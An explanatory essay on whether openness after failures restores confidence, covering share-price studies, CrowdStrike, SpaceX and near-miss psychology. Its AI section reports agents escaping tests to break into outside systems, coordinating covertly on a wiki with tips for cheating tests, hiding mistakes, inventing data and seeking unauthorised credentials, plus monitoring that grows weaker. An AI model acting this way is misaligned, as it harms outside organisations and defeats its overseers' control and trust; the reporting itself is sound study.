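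The two-day fall after a pilot-error crash averaged about $31 million in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that about $10 million of it came from higher insurance premiums, which had little to do with passengers' opinions.

All these crashes were fatal, so the studies don't show how investors respond when everyone survives. Share prices should usually fall less in that case, since there are fewer claims to pay. Rose also pointed out that people may learn little from even a fatal crash, because they never expected the risk to be zero.

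Falling share prices do not necessarily make flying safer. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large price movements after accidents but concluded that these gave airlines no direct incentive to improve safety. They attributed the movements to traders using airline shares as short-term investments.

### Companies that recovered, and how researchers chose them

On this subject, managers most often quote Knight and Pretty's *The Impact of Catastrophes on Shareholder Value* (1996), which followed 15 companies after disasters and divided them into "recoverers" and "non-recoverers". Diamond's *Insurance not the disaster cure-all* gives the main figures. Recoverers lost about 5 per cent of their value at first but were 5 per cent above their starting point by the fiftieth trading day. Non-recoverers lost about 11 per cent at first and almost 15 per cent within a year.

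Knight and Pretty argued that a catastrophe affects a share price in two ways. Investors estimate the financial loss, and they learn how good the managers are. If the managers handle the aftermath well enough, the good news about them can outweigh the loss.

The figures can't establish this, because the study sorted companies by the outcome it was meant to explain. Suppose 100 companies' shares drift at random for a year after a disaster, with an average abnormal return of zero and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The better half will end the year up about 20 per cent on average, and the worse half down about 20 per cent, even if all the managers are equally good. A fairer test would sort companies by something known at the time, such as whether they published the cause within a month, and compare their share prices.

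The groups differed in more than management. *Measuring the effect* (Kippenberger, 1999) reports that non-recoverers tended to have had accidents with many deaths and to face questions about management's responsibility for them. This suggests that non-fatal failures should do less lasting damage, but 15 cases are too few to separate the effect of the deaths from that of the response.

The sponsors also had a stake in the findings. The insurance broker Sedgwick commissioned the original study, according to *Protecting value in the face of mass fatality events* (2025), and Diamond worked for a Sedgwick company that sold advice on managing risk. Pretty later examined 300 corporate crises over 40 years in work published with another broker, Aon (Resilience First, 2021). More than a tenth of those crises destroyed over half of the company's value (Pretty, *Respecting the Grey Swan*).

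### Why a prompt recall can cost more

In an event study of American product recalls, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that proactive recalls, in which a company recalls a dangerous product early, reduced companies' value more than passive recalls, in which it waits. This held whatever the type of company or product. If investors rewarded openness, companies that acted early should have lost less.

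Investors may take a company's quick response to a defect as a sign of severity. They can't inspect the defect themselves, but they know that the company has, and they may conclude that it would act so quickly only if the danger were serious.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that 100 companies find defects, 40 serious and 60 minor. Companies act promptly on 30 of the serious defects and 20 of the minor ones, and slowly on the rest. Serious defects then account for 60 per cent of prompt recalls and 20 per cent of slow ones. If a serious defect reduces a company's value by 5 per cent and a minor one by 1 per cent, investors should mark down a prompt company by 3.4 per cent and a slow one by 1.8 per cent.

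In this example, nobody thinks the prompt companies are less honest. A customer could reasonably trust them more, while an investor who agreed still sold the shares. The penalty also doesn't show whether waiting would have cost less in the end, because a company that delays the recall of a serious defect may injure more people and lose money over it later.

Other studies of recalls have reached different conclusions. In China, passive recalls were associated with larger losses than proactive ones. The Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* analyzes 280 recalls and reports that voluntary recalls and efforts to put things right were best for long-term value. Investors may react badly to the news and later find that the company avoided something worse. But unrelated news affects long-term results more than short-term ones, and companies that recall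 products voluntarily may be better run in other ways.

Investors have also responded to what companies said after a crisis. Marcus and Goodman examined 112 company statements from 15 crises. Research assistants classed a statement as accommodating if the company accepted responsibility or acted to remedy a problem, and as defensive if it denied the problem or played it down. The table gives the average abnormal return around the time each statement appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, with the number of statements in brackets.

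| Type of crisis | Defensive | Accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | +0.89% (20) | −0.78% (33) |
| Scandal | −2.68% (10) | +3.22% (19) |
| Unsafe product | −0.08% (12) | −0.19% (18) |

The difference after scandals is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but the evidence for a difference after accidents is weaker (p = 0.08). Marcus and Goodman argue that accidents have identifiable victims with lawyers, so admitting responsibility can be expensive, and that a company can plausibly blame bad luck. After a scandal, a company risks smaller payments, and its denials are hard to believe.

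This is almost the reverse of the accountant experiments, in which apology worked better after a lapse of competence and denial worked better after a lapse of honesty. The students in those experiments were deciding whether to rely on someone, whereas the shareholders were estimating how much the company would have to pay. One of the statements classed as accommodating was McDonnell Douglas's announcement that it was speeding up work to fit safer locks to the cargo doors of its DC-10 airliners, which was good news for passengers regardless of its effect on the share price.

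Of the 53 statements about accidents, 26 came from the owner of Three Mile Island, the site of the only nuclear accident in the sample. The average abnormal return was about +1.8 per cent for its 8 defensive statements and about −0.3 per cent for its 18 accommodating ones. However, the defensive statements' advantage came entirely from three large rises, all more than three years after the accident, which other news about the company could easily explain.

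### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, though no one is known to have died as a result. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

CrowdStrike's chief executive said on the day of the crash that the cause was a defect, not a cyberattack. The company published a preliminary review on 24 July and a full root-cause analysis on 6 August. One part of the software was built to receive 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. When the update required the twenty-first, the program tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike admitted that its tests had missed the mismatch and that it had not released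 the update in stages, which would have limited the damage.

Its share price fell 11 per cent, from $343 on 18 July to $305 the next day, and another 13 per cent on the next trading day. The American market moved by about 1 per cent or less on each day, so nearly all of the fall was abnormal. The price dropped about 10 per cent more on 30 July, after news that Delta Air Lines had hired a prominent lawyer to seek damages. By 2 August it was $218, more than a third below its level before the failure.

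The root-cause analysis came out four days later, close to the low point. The whole market had just fallen sharply and was beginning to rebound, so the timing doesn't show that the analysis contributed to the recovery that followed.

For the quarter that ended in October, CrowdStrike reported retaining about 97 per cent of its subscription revenue, within about half a percentage point of the earlier rate. This is good evidence that most customers stayed, but weaker evidence that they trusted the company as much as before, because replacing security software across a large organisation is slow and risky, and many customers were in the middle of long contracts. CrowdStrike also offered them extra products on generous terms, much like the hotel's free suite.

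By 26 November the share price was about $364, roughly 6 per cent above its level before the failure. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen about 9 per cent over the same period. The price had recovered, but the cumulative abnormal return was still slightly negative for a share with a beta of 1 or more. In February 2025 the price passed $400, well ahead of the market. By then, months of new sales, profit forecasts and enthusiasm for technology shares could also have affected it.

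### SpaceX's aborted launch

SpaceX's case shows how easily headline writers can blame a failure for a fall in share price that had already happened. The company listed its shares on 12 June 2026 at $135, and within days they peaked at $225. By the afternoon of 16 July they had dropped to about $133. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026) blamed fading excitement about the listing and doubts about profits. The company had lost $4.9 billion the year before.

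SpaceX planned to launch its giant Starship rocket on an uncrewed test flight that evening. Mirza (2026), in *SpaceX shares slip below IPO price after Starship launch abort*, gives the figures needed to put events in order:

| 16 July 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Close of normal trading | $131.11, down 3.08% on the day |
| 6:45 p.m.: launch window opens | |
| Minutes later: computers abort the launch as the engines ignite | |
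| After-hours trading | As low as $124 |

Despite the headline, the shares had already closed below $135 before the abort, so only the after-hours fall from $131.11 to $124 can be a reaction to it. That is a drop of 5.4 per cent, but it can't be reliably converted into an abnormal return. Few people trade after hours, and $124 was the lowest price that evening, not a price at which the shares settled. Five weeks of trading is also too short to estimate beta in the usual way.

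Even if the abort caused the whole drop, investors may not have thought Starship more dangerous, because a delay costs shareholders money even when it prevents an explosion. Elon Musk, the chief executive, explained that evening that some engines had failed to start, which triggered an automatic abort. He said SpaceX would replace two engines and probably try again early the next week. For a future passenger, this is mixed news, because the engines failed but the system caught the problem while the rocket was still on the ground.

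SpaceX's shares did not rise after a success either. Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, and the share price fell by about 1 per cent (Tangermann 2026, *SpaceX Stock Slides After What Should Have Been Its Triumphant Moment*). Investors may already have expected the success, or they may have been thinking about the losses in SpaceX's AI business. Either way, the fall is a poor measure of confidence in the rocket.

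### AI incidents in company filings

Investors can react only to failures they hear about, and companies seldom report failures of their AI systems in the documents they must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from a public database, built mainly from news reports, to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed in the 12 months after each incident.

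| What they found in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 cases had general language that matched both the technology and the kind of harm involved. To check their search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently unreported incidents and found nothing they had missed.

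Financial costs and legal trouble seem to have mattered in the few exceptions. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell houses. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge for Cruise. Severe incidents were not detectably more likely to appear, but with only seven cases, the study could have missed even a large difference.

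Chincholikar and Chawla stress that these omissions are not evidence of wrongdoing. American companies must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many AI incidents cost a large company almost nothing. Companies may also have acknowledged incidents on their websites or in the press, neither of which the study covered.

Larger studies have found a similar pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk in its disclosures before the incident or in its next filing. Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent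 of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of news. In Britain, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) searched 9,821 annual reports and found seven that disclosed a harm from AI, although 41 per cent of the 2025 reports mentioned AI as a risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Like the range in the vaccine experiments, the warning may have made the bad news less surprising. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Disclosure to investors may therefore improve safety even where it doesn't affect the share price.

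### Investors and passengers can disagree

Two DC-10 airliner crashes show how far a share price can diverge from the behaviour of the people who use the product. Both crashes were fatal, but Rose's review gives figures for investors and passengers after each.

| Crash | Shares in the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, May 1979 | Fell about 10% in four days, then another 10% when regulators grounded the DC-10 | No consistent shift away from the DC-10 on 18 routes over the next six months |
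| Sioux City, July 1989 | Fell 0.9% the next day, against 0.7% for the market | About one in three avoided the DC-10 in the first two weeks; bookings were within 10% of normal by the eighth week |

In 1979 investors had reason to fear that regulators would demand expensive changes to the aircraft. In 1989 they apparently expected no such expense, even though many passengers chose other planes. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1979 study looked at six-month periods and could have missed a brief reaction. But the share price in the summer of 1989 did not reflect passengers' loss of confidence.

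A share price can also recover because another part of the business is doing well. Samsung's shares reached a record high in January 2017, within months of the Galaxy Note 7's withdrawal, helped by profits from memory chips. Also, only people still willing to trade a share set its price. Shareholders who lose faith in a company can sell to more optimistic investors, but a city can't replace residents who are afraid of its driverless taxis.

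## Have AI companies' incident reports raised confidence in AI?

AI companies seldom mention their systems' failures in their filings for investors. But in the summer of 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began publishing long accounts of such failures on their websites. Most involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and several of the agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. No one seems to have been physically hurt. Polls since then show no rise in public confidence in AI, but they can't show whether confidence would have been lower if the companies had kept quiet.

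### Who told the public, and how soon

| Incident | Who told the public first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July | One day after OpenAI made the connection |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Anthropic, on 30 July | Six days after it found the incidents, and up to four months after they happened |
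| A Claude model acts without permission in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, on 4 August | Within five weeks of the test |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers, on 4 September, and Reuters | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September; employees said they had known for weeks |
| A Claude model breaks into outside systems in January | Anthropic, on 9 September | About eight months after it happened |
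| Six further cases at OpenAI | OpenAI, on 16 September | About eleven months after the earliest |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced in July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their skill at cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when they got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers.

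OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which included facts that reflect badly on the company. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet and use a message board that agents had improvised. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen and let the tests resume.

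Outsiders could check what happened at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had its own records and wrote its own review. What happened inside OpenAI was harder to check. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to confirm its findings, and invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to write a separate report. But as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI set the terms. The researchers had a few days on site, and their review covered about one week of activity. It left out a break-in to OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which came out the same day as the reports, lists what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

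OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding three incidents within a day. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic's admission is better evidence of honesty because the public might otherwise never have heard of the incidents.

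In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, which is an AI system's failure to act as people intend. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. In September Anthropic revised both judgements. It said the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same test, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

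These corrections made Anthropic look worse, which is a reason to believe them. But anyone who read only the July report got too favourable a picture. The report was also incomplete, because the first search had missed the January incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

Anthropic published a transcript of the incident that worried it most, so other researchers can compare the company's interpretation with the record. Anthropic also signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks for its review, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. As written, the agreement allows a much broader review than the one OpenAI allowed.

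The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident with Claude. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the institute deliberately gave the model internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the institute ran the test, the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's word. Both organisations published longer analyses in October, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

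### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to swap messages, including tips on cheating in tests OpenAI had set them. Estimates of the number of posts range from about 15,000 to 18,000. A group called the Nightingale Collective published the story on 4 September. Its researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outsiders could therefore check this incident more easily than the others, even though OpenAI had told the public nothing about it.

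Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the activity. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which suggests someone at the company had found out and stopped the agents.

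OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki earlier. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked whether the company knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. In its July updates, OpenAI said it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. That may have been true, since posting on a wiki that anyone can edit is less serious than breaking into a company, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that thousands of messages were on somebody else's website.

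After the news broke, the European Commission confirmed that European regulators had received a report, but would not say when. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the worst. It is unclear whether the wiki counted as a serious incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. In any case, a report to a regulator cannot raise public confidence if the public never hears of it.

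### OpenAI's reporting framework

In its statement on the wiki, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when and how it should share such incidents. Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six more cases. In these cases, models had hidden mistakes, invented data, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, or put files on public websites without asking. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's own logs, so outsiders have little to check its account against.

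Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** It aims to publish within twelve business days.
- **Larger investigation:** Publication takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve outsiders.

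These targets would probably not have applied to OpenAI's two best-known incidents, the Hugging Face breach and the wiki. Both involved outsiders, so they would probably have gone on the slow track. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. If managers overrule an employee who wants to disclose something, the employee can appeal to senior leaders. That is little help if those leaders want to keep it quiet, as the employees who spoke to Reuters alleged.

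The companies disclosed incidents more quickly without the targets when they chose to. OpenAI took one day to admit its role in the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic took four business days to report its first three incidents. The framework is more likely to make a difference in minor cases, which a company could otherwise leave unreported for months.

### The companies' case for disclosure

The companies justify disclosure mostly on safety grounds. In July, OpenAI said it was sharing its early findings to help people who defend computer networks understand what AI models can now do. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common standard for disclosure, and that OpenAI hoped its reports would help shape one. Chen also described disclosure as a way to give the public more insight into the company's safety work.

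Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement is the best evidence for the safety argument. Anthropic had not known about its own incidents, some of them more than three months old, until the announcement prompted it to look. It then warned the affected organisations, stopped its cybersecurity tests and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. A report that leads a rival to discover an undetected break-in is useful even if it also frightens the public.

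### What the polls found

Reuters and Ipsos conducted the poll closest in time to the disclosures, questioning 1,277 American adults online from 17 to 20 September. Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, while 11 per cent thought the effect was positive. The poll also found that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

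The 39 per cent figure was the highest since pollsters first asked the question in March, but the increase could be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is roughly 4 points.

Concern about AI was growing long before the incident reports. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, before any of the disclosures, 52 per cent said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021 (Tangermann, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*).

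Two other polls from the autumn also found public concern about AI. On 18 September, in *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News reported that pessimism outweighed optimism and that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That worry closely matches what the companies had been disclosing, but one poll can't show that the disclosures caused it. A survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (AP, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). They may have thought so because they had read about the incidents or because they feared for their jobs.

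None of these questions is about whether a particular company is honest about its failures. The closest is in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), from 13 November, which covers the leaders of major AI companies as a group. Someone who admired Anthropic's September report and resented OpenAI's silence about the wiki would have to give one answer for both. No pollster seems to have published a comparison of AI companies' openness.

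### Why a relative gain could be invisible

Even a larger change in the Reuters/Ipsos figures would be hard to attribute to disclosure, because so much else happened between the two polls. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Major AI companies called for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of respondents in the September poll said they had followed that news.

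The disclosures may have had opposite effects on confidence. Between the two polls, Americans could learn that OpenAI had not told them about the wiki and that Anthropic had volunteered a fourth incident. OpenAI published its framework the day before the September interviews began, so few respondents could have known much about it. The August poll also doesn't provide a baseline from before the disclosures, because both companies had published their first reports in July.

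Some disclosures also contained warnings. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for the world. When OpenAI launched the framework, Chen said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to expand responsibly at full speed. A reader who became more worried after such a statement might have been responding to the incident, the warning or both.

For these reasons, a relative gain could exist without showing up in any poll. Negative views of AI rose from 36 to 39 per cent. Suppose they would have reached 43 per cent if OpenAI had denied involvement in the Hugging Face breach and a newspaper had exposed it. Openness would then have kept negative views 4 points lower, but polls would still show only the 3-point rise.

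OpenAI admitted the breach but not the wiki, which allows a rough comparison. Its August statements won some praise from close observers. For example, when OpenAI acknowledged that it needed stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, called this "a very good admission and change". The wiki incident was less serious, but much of the criticism after that story was about secrecy. Ryan promised congressional hearings if his party won the House.

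This fits the experiments in which people thought better of a speaker who confessed than of one exposed by someone else. But it reflects the reactions of a few commentators and politicians, not the public. Openness did not stop criticism of the Hugging Face breach either. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency.

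### Why the reports may not have reassured people

Many people's doubts about AI have little to do with agents escaping from tests. In the Pew survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next two decades. Someone who expects job losses could believe every word of an incident report and still tell a pollster that AI is bad for society.

Repeated incidents probably made matters worse, since earlier studies found that people forgive robots and companies less readily after a second failure. By 16 September the public had heard of 13 incidents involving OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in two months. Meta had reported one too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). However, the number of reports is a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, because several incidents were months old and the companies found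 them only when they searched their records. A company that searches 481 million transcripts is likely to report more failures than one that searches none, even if its models behave better.

One of OpenAI's first repairs also failed. In early July its security staff rebuilt the service that the agents had been using, which incidentally deleted their message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board and were back on the internet. Like Samsung when it issued replacement phones, OpenAI had removed a symptom before it understood the cause. The public learned of the failed repair only in August, so it can't explain the reaction in July, but it gave later readers a reason to doubt the next repair.

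Outsiders can hardly test the fixes that followed these incidents. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic recreated its most worrying incident in a simulation, where the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. That reduction of more than 60 per cent would have been enough to restore confidence in the air taxi example. But Anthropic doubts how far the result applies to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. It also found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the incident.

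Each new model weakens the evidence further. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Monitoring that would have caught the agents in July may therefore miss their successors. OpenAI has since offered to let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company as assessors. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think this falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI promised.

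Critics also object that the companies report on themselves. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* in October 2025 that people deserve more than a company's word that it has dealt with a safety problem. The wiki supports this objection, because OpenAI decided for itself whether the public should know, and the public found out anyway. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees a similar danger in recent firings at OpenAI. If employees fear for their jobs, a framework that relies on them to flag incidents will miss some.

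Anthropic's corrections are evidence on the other side, since it withdrew a flattering explanation that few outsiders could have refuted, though no outsider could be sure that it would. Outside reviewers also have a conflict of interest. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the companies for access and so have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

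The alternative is to require companies to report. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered OpenAI's incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) set out the choices involved in designing a reporting system, starting with its purpose. Their definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm, so it would cover near misses.

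The September poll suggests that the public shares some of these doubts. Many respondents lacked confidence that AI companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. But the pollsters did not ask whether people had read any of the reports, or whether they would have found the reports more believable if an independent author had written them.

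Finally, people may have blamed AI as a whole, through the trust transfer that the drone experiment also suggested. This would be partly reasonable, because Anthropic found similar incidents of its own within a day of starting to look, which suggested that the problem went beyond OpenAI. But if people judge all AI companies alike, a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds has to do the work and face the bad headlines, yet loses as much public confidence as a rival that never looks.

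## When is the added confidence a mistake?

When confidence in a technology rises after a failure, the added confidence may be a mistake, because people can see that everyone survived but can't easily tell whether good design or luck saved them. Polls show no rise in confidence in AI since companies began publishing their incident reports.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated the manager of an uncrewed space mission who, short of time, had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because of the angle the sun happened to be at. In a third, the sun's angle was different and the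 mission failed.

The manager made the same decisions each time. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. Yet the near miss had shown that the flaw was real, which should have counted against him.

In another study by the researchers, described in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, participants decided whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75 per cent of that half chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

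Those who knew the rover had escaped earlier storms felt safer, even though both groups put the risk at 40 per cent. They might reasonably have taken the escapes as evidence that the true risk was lower, but a few escapes would have proved little. A rover with a 40 per cent chance of being wrecked in each storm would survive three of them about 22 per cent of the time.

Psychologists call the wider tendency to judge a decision by its result outcome bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to rate, from −3 to 3, a decision to operate on a man with a heart condition when the operation kills 8 per cent of patients. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision about two-thirds of a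 standard deviation higher after a success.

In that experiment everyone knew the odds, so the outcome added no information about them. After a real accident the odds are usually unknown and the outcome is some evidence about them, so people are right to give it some weight but mistaken to give it too much. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes evidence that experts can make this mistake too, with outcome bias affecting what pilots learn from close calls.

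### "It didn't happen" and "it almost happened"

The same near miss can reassure or alarm people, depending on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

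The researchers call the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. The alarming description seems mainly to cancel the false reassurance. According to *Interpreting near misses* (Sandman, 2014), people who hear of a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who have not heard of any near miss.

Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) used another hurricane experiment to look for the reason. The description changed participants' optimism but not their general willingness to take risks, and the more optimistic people took fewer precautions. This fits the rover experiment, in which people felt safer without changing their estimate of the odds.

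The way a near miss is described may also explain why the drone incident discussed earlier reduced trust, while the near miss in Dillon and Tinsley's study did not count against the manager. Mehta and colleagues told participants about the drone in a news story, which presented its near collision with a passenger jet as a disaster that almost happened. A company announcement that the safety systems worked would present the same event as a disaster that was prevented.

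The added confidence can be a mistake even when the operator is honest, because good safety measures and luck can both contribute to a safe outcome. After an emergency landing, an airline can accurately report that the crew followed its training and everyone walked away. If the runway also happened to be dry and the wind light, leaving that out makes the aircraft look safer than it is.

### How little one survival proves

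Statistics can put a limit on how much a run of survivals proves. Let q be the chance that a failure kills somebody, and suppose that this chance is the same for each failure and that the failures are independent. The chance that nobody dies in n failures is then (1 − q)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

- (1 − q)^n = 0.05
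- q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures, all survived | Upper bound on the chance that a failure kills |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After one non-fatal failure, as many as 19 in 20 such failures could still be fatal, at the 95% confidence level. After five with no deaths, nearly half could be. For longer records without a death, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of failures.

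The bound shows how high the risk could be if the record were the only evidence. It is not a best guess, because there is usually other evidence. The Soyuz launch abort of 2018 was the third with a crew on board, after those in 1975 and 1983, and all three crews survived. Three survivals give a bound of 63 per cent, which nobody who knows the Soyuz would take as an estimate. Engineers have better reasons for confidence, because they designed the escape system for this purpose and tested it. In the Bayesian model of the air taxi and the rocket, such knowledge belongs in the starting beliefs.

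The calculation can also be too generous. Five survived engine failures in good weather are not independent tests of what happens in a storm.

### The rescue of the *Republic*

Early on 23 January 1909, the Italian ship *Florida* struck the liner *Republic* in fog off Nantucket, Massachusetts. The death toll from the collision is usually put at six, three passengers on the *Republic* and three crew members on the *Florida*. Nobody drowned when the *Republic* sank from the damage, but the deaths in the collision mean that its loss was not strictly a non-fatal failure.

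Jack Binns, the *Republic*'s wireless operator, called for help. Lifeboats ferried the passengers to the *Florida*, which was damaged but afloat. Another liner, the *Baltic*, took about twelve hours to find the two ships, and boats then carried more than 1,500 people to it. The *Republic* did not sink until the following night, about 38 hours after the collision. Newspapers made Binns a hero.

Histories of the *Titanic* often connect this rescue with a belief that a liner did not need a lifeboat seat for everyone, because the boats only had to ferry people to a rescue ship and could make several trips. When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, its boats had room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and about 1,500 died.

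At most, the *Republic* rescue made people less inclined to change the rules that let the *Titanic* sail without enough lifeboats for everyone aboard. Britain's Board of Trade had set those rules before the rescue, in 1894, when the largest liners were far smaller, and the *Titanic* carried more boats than they required.

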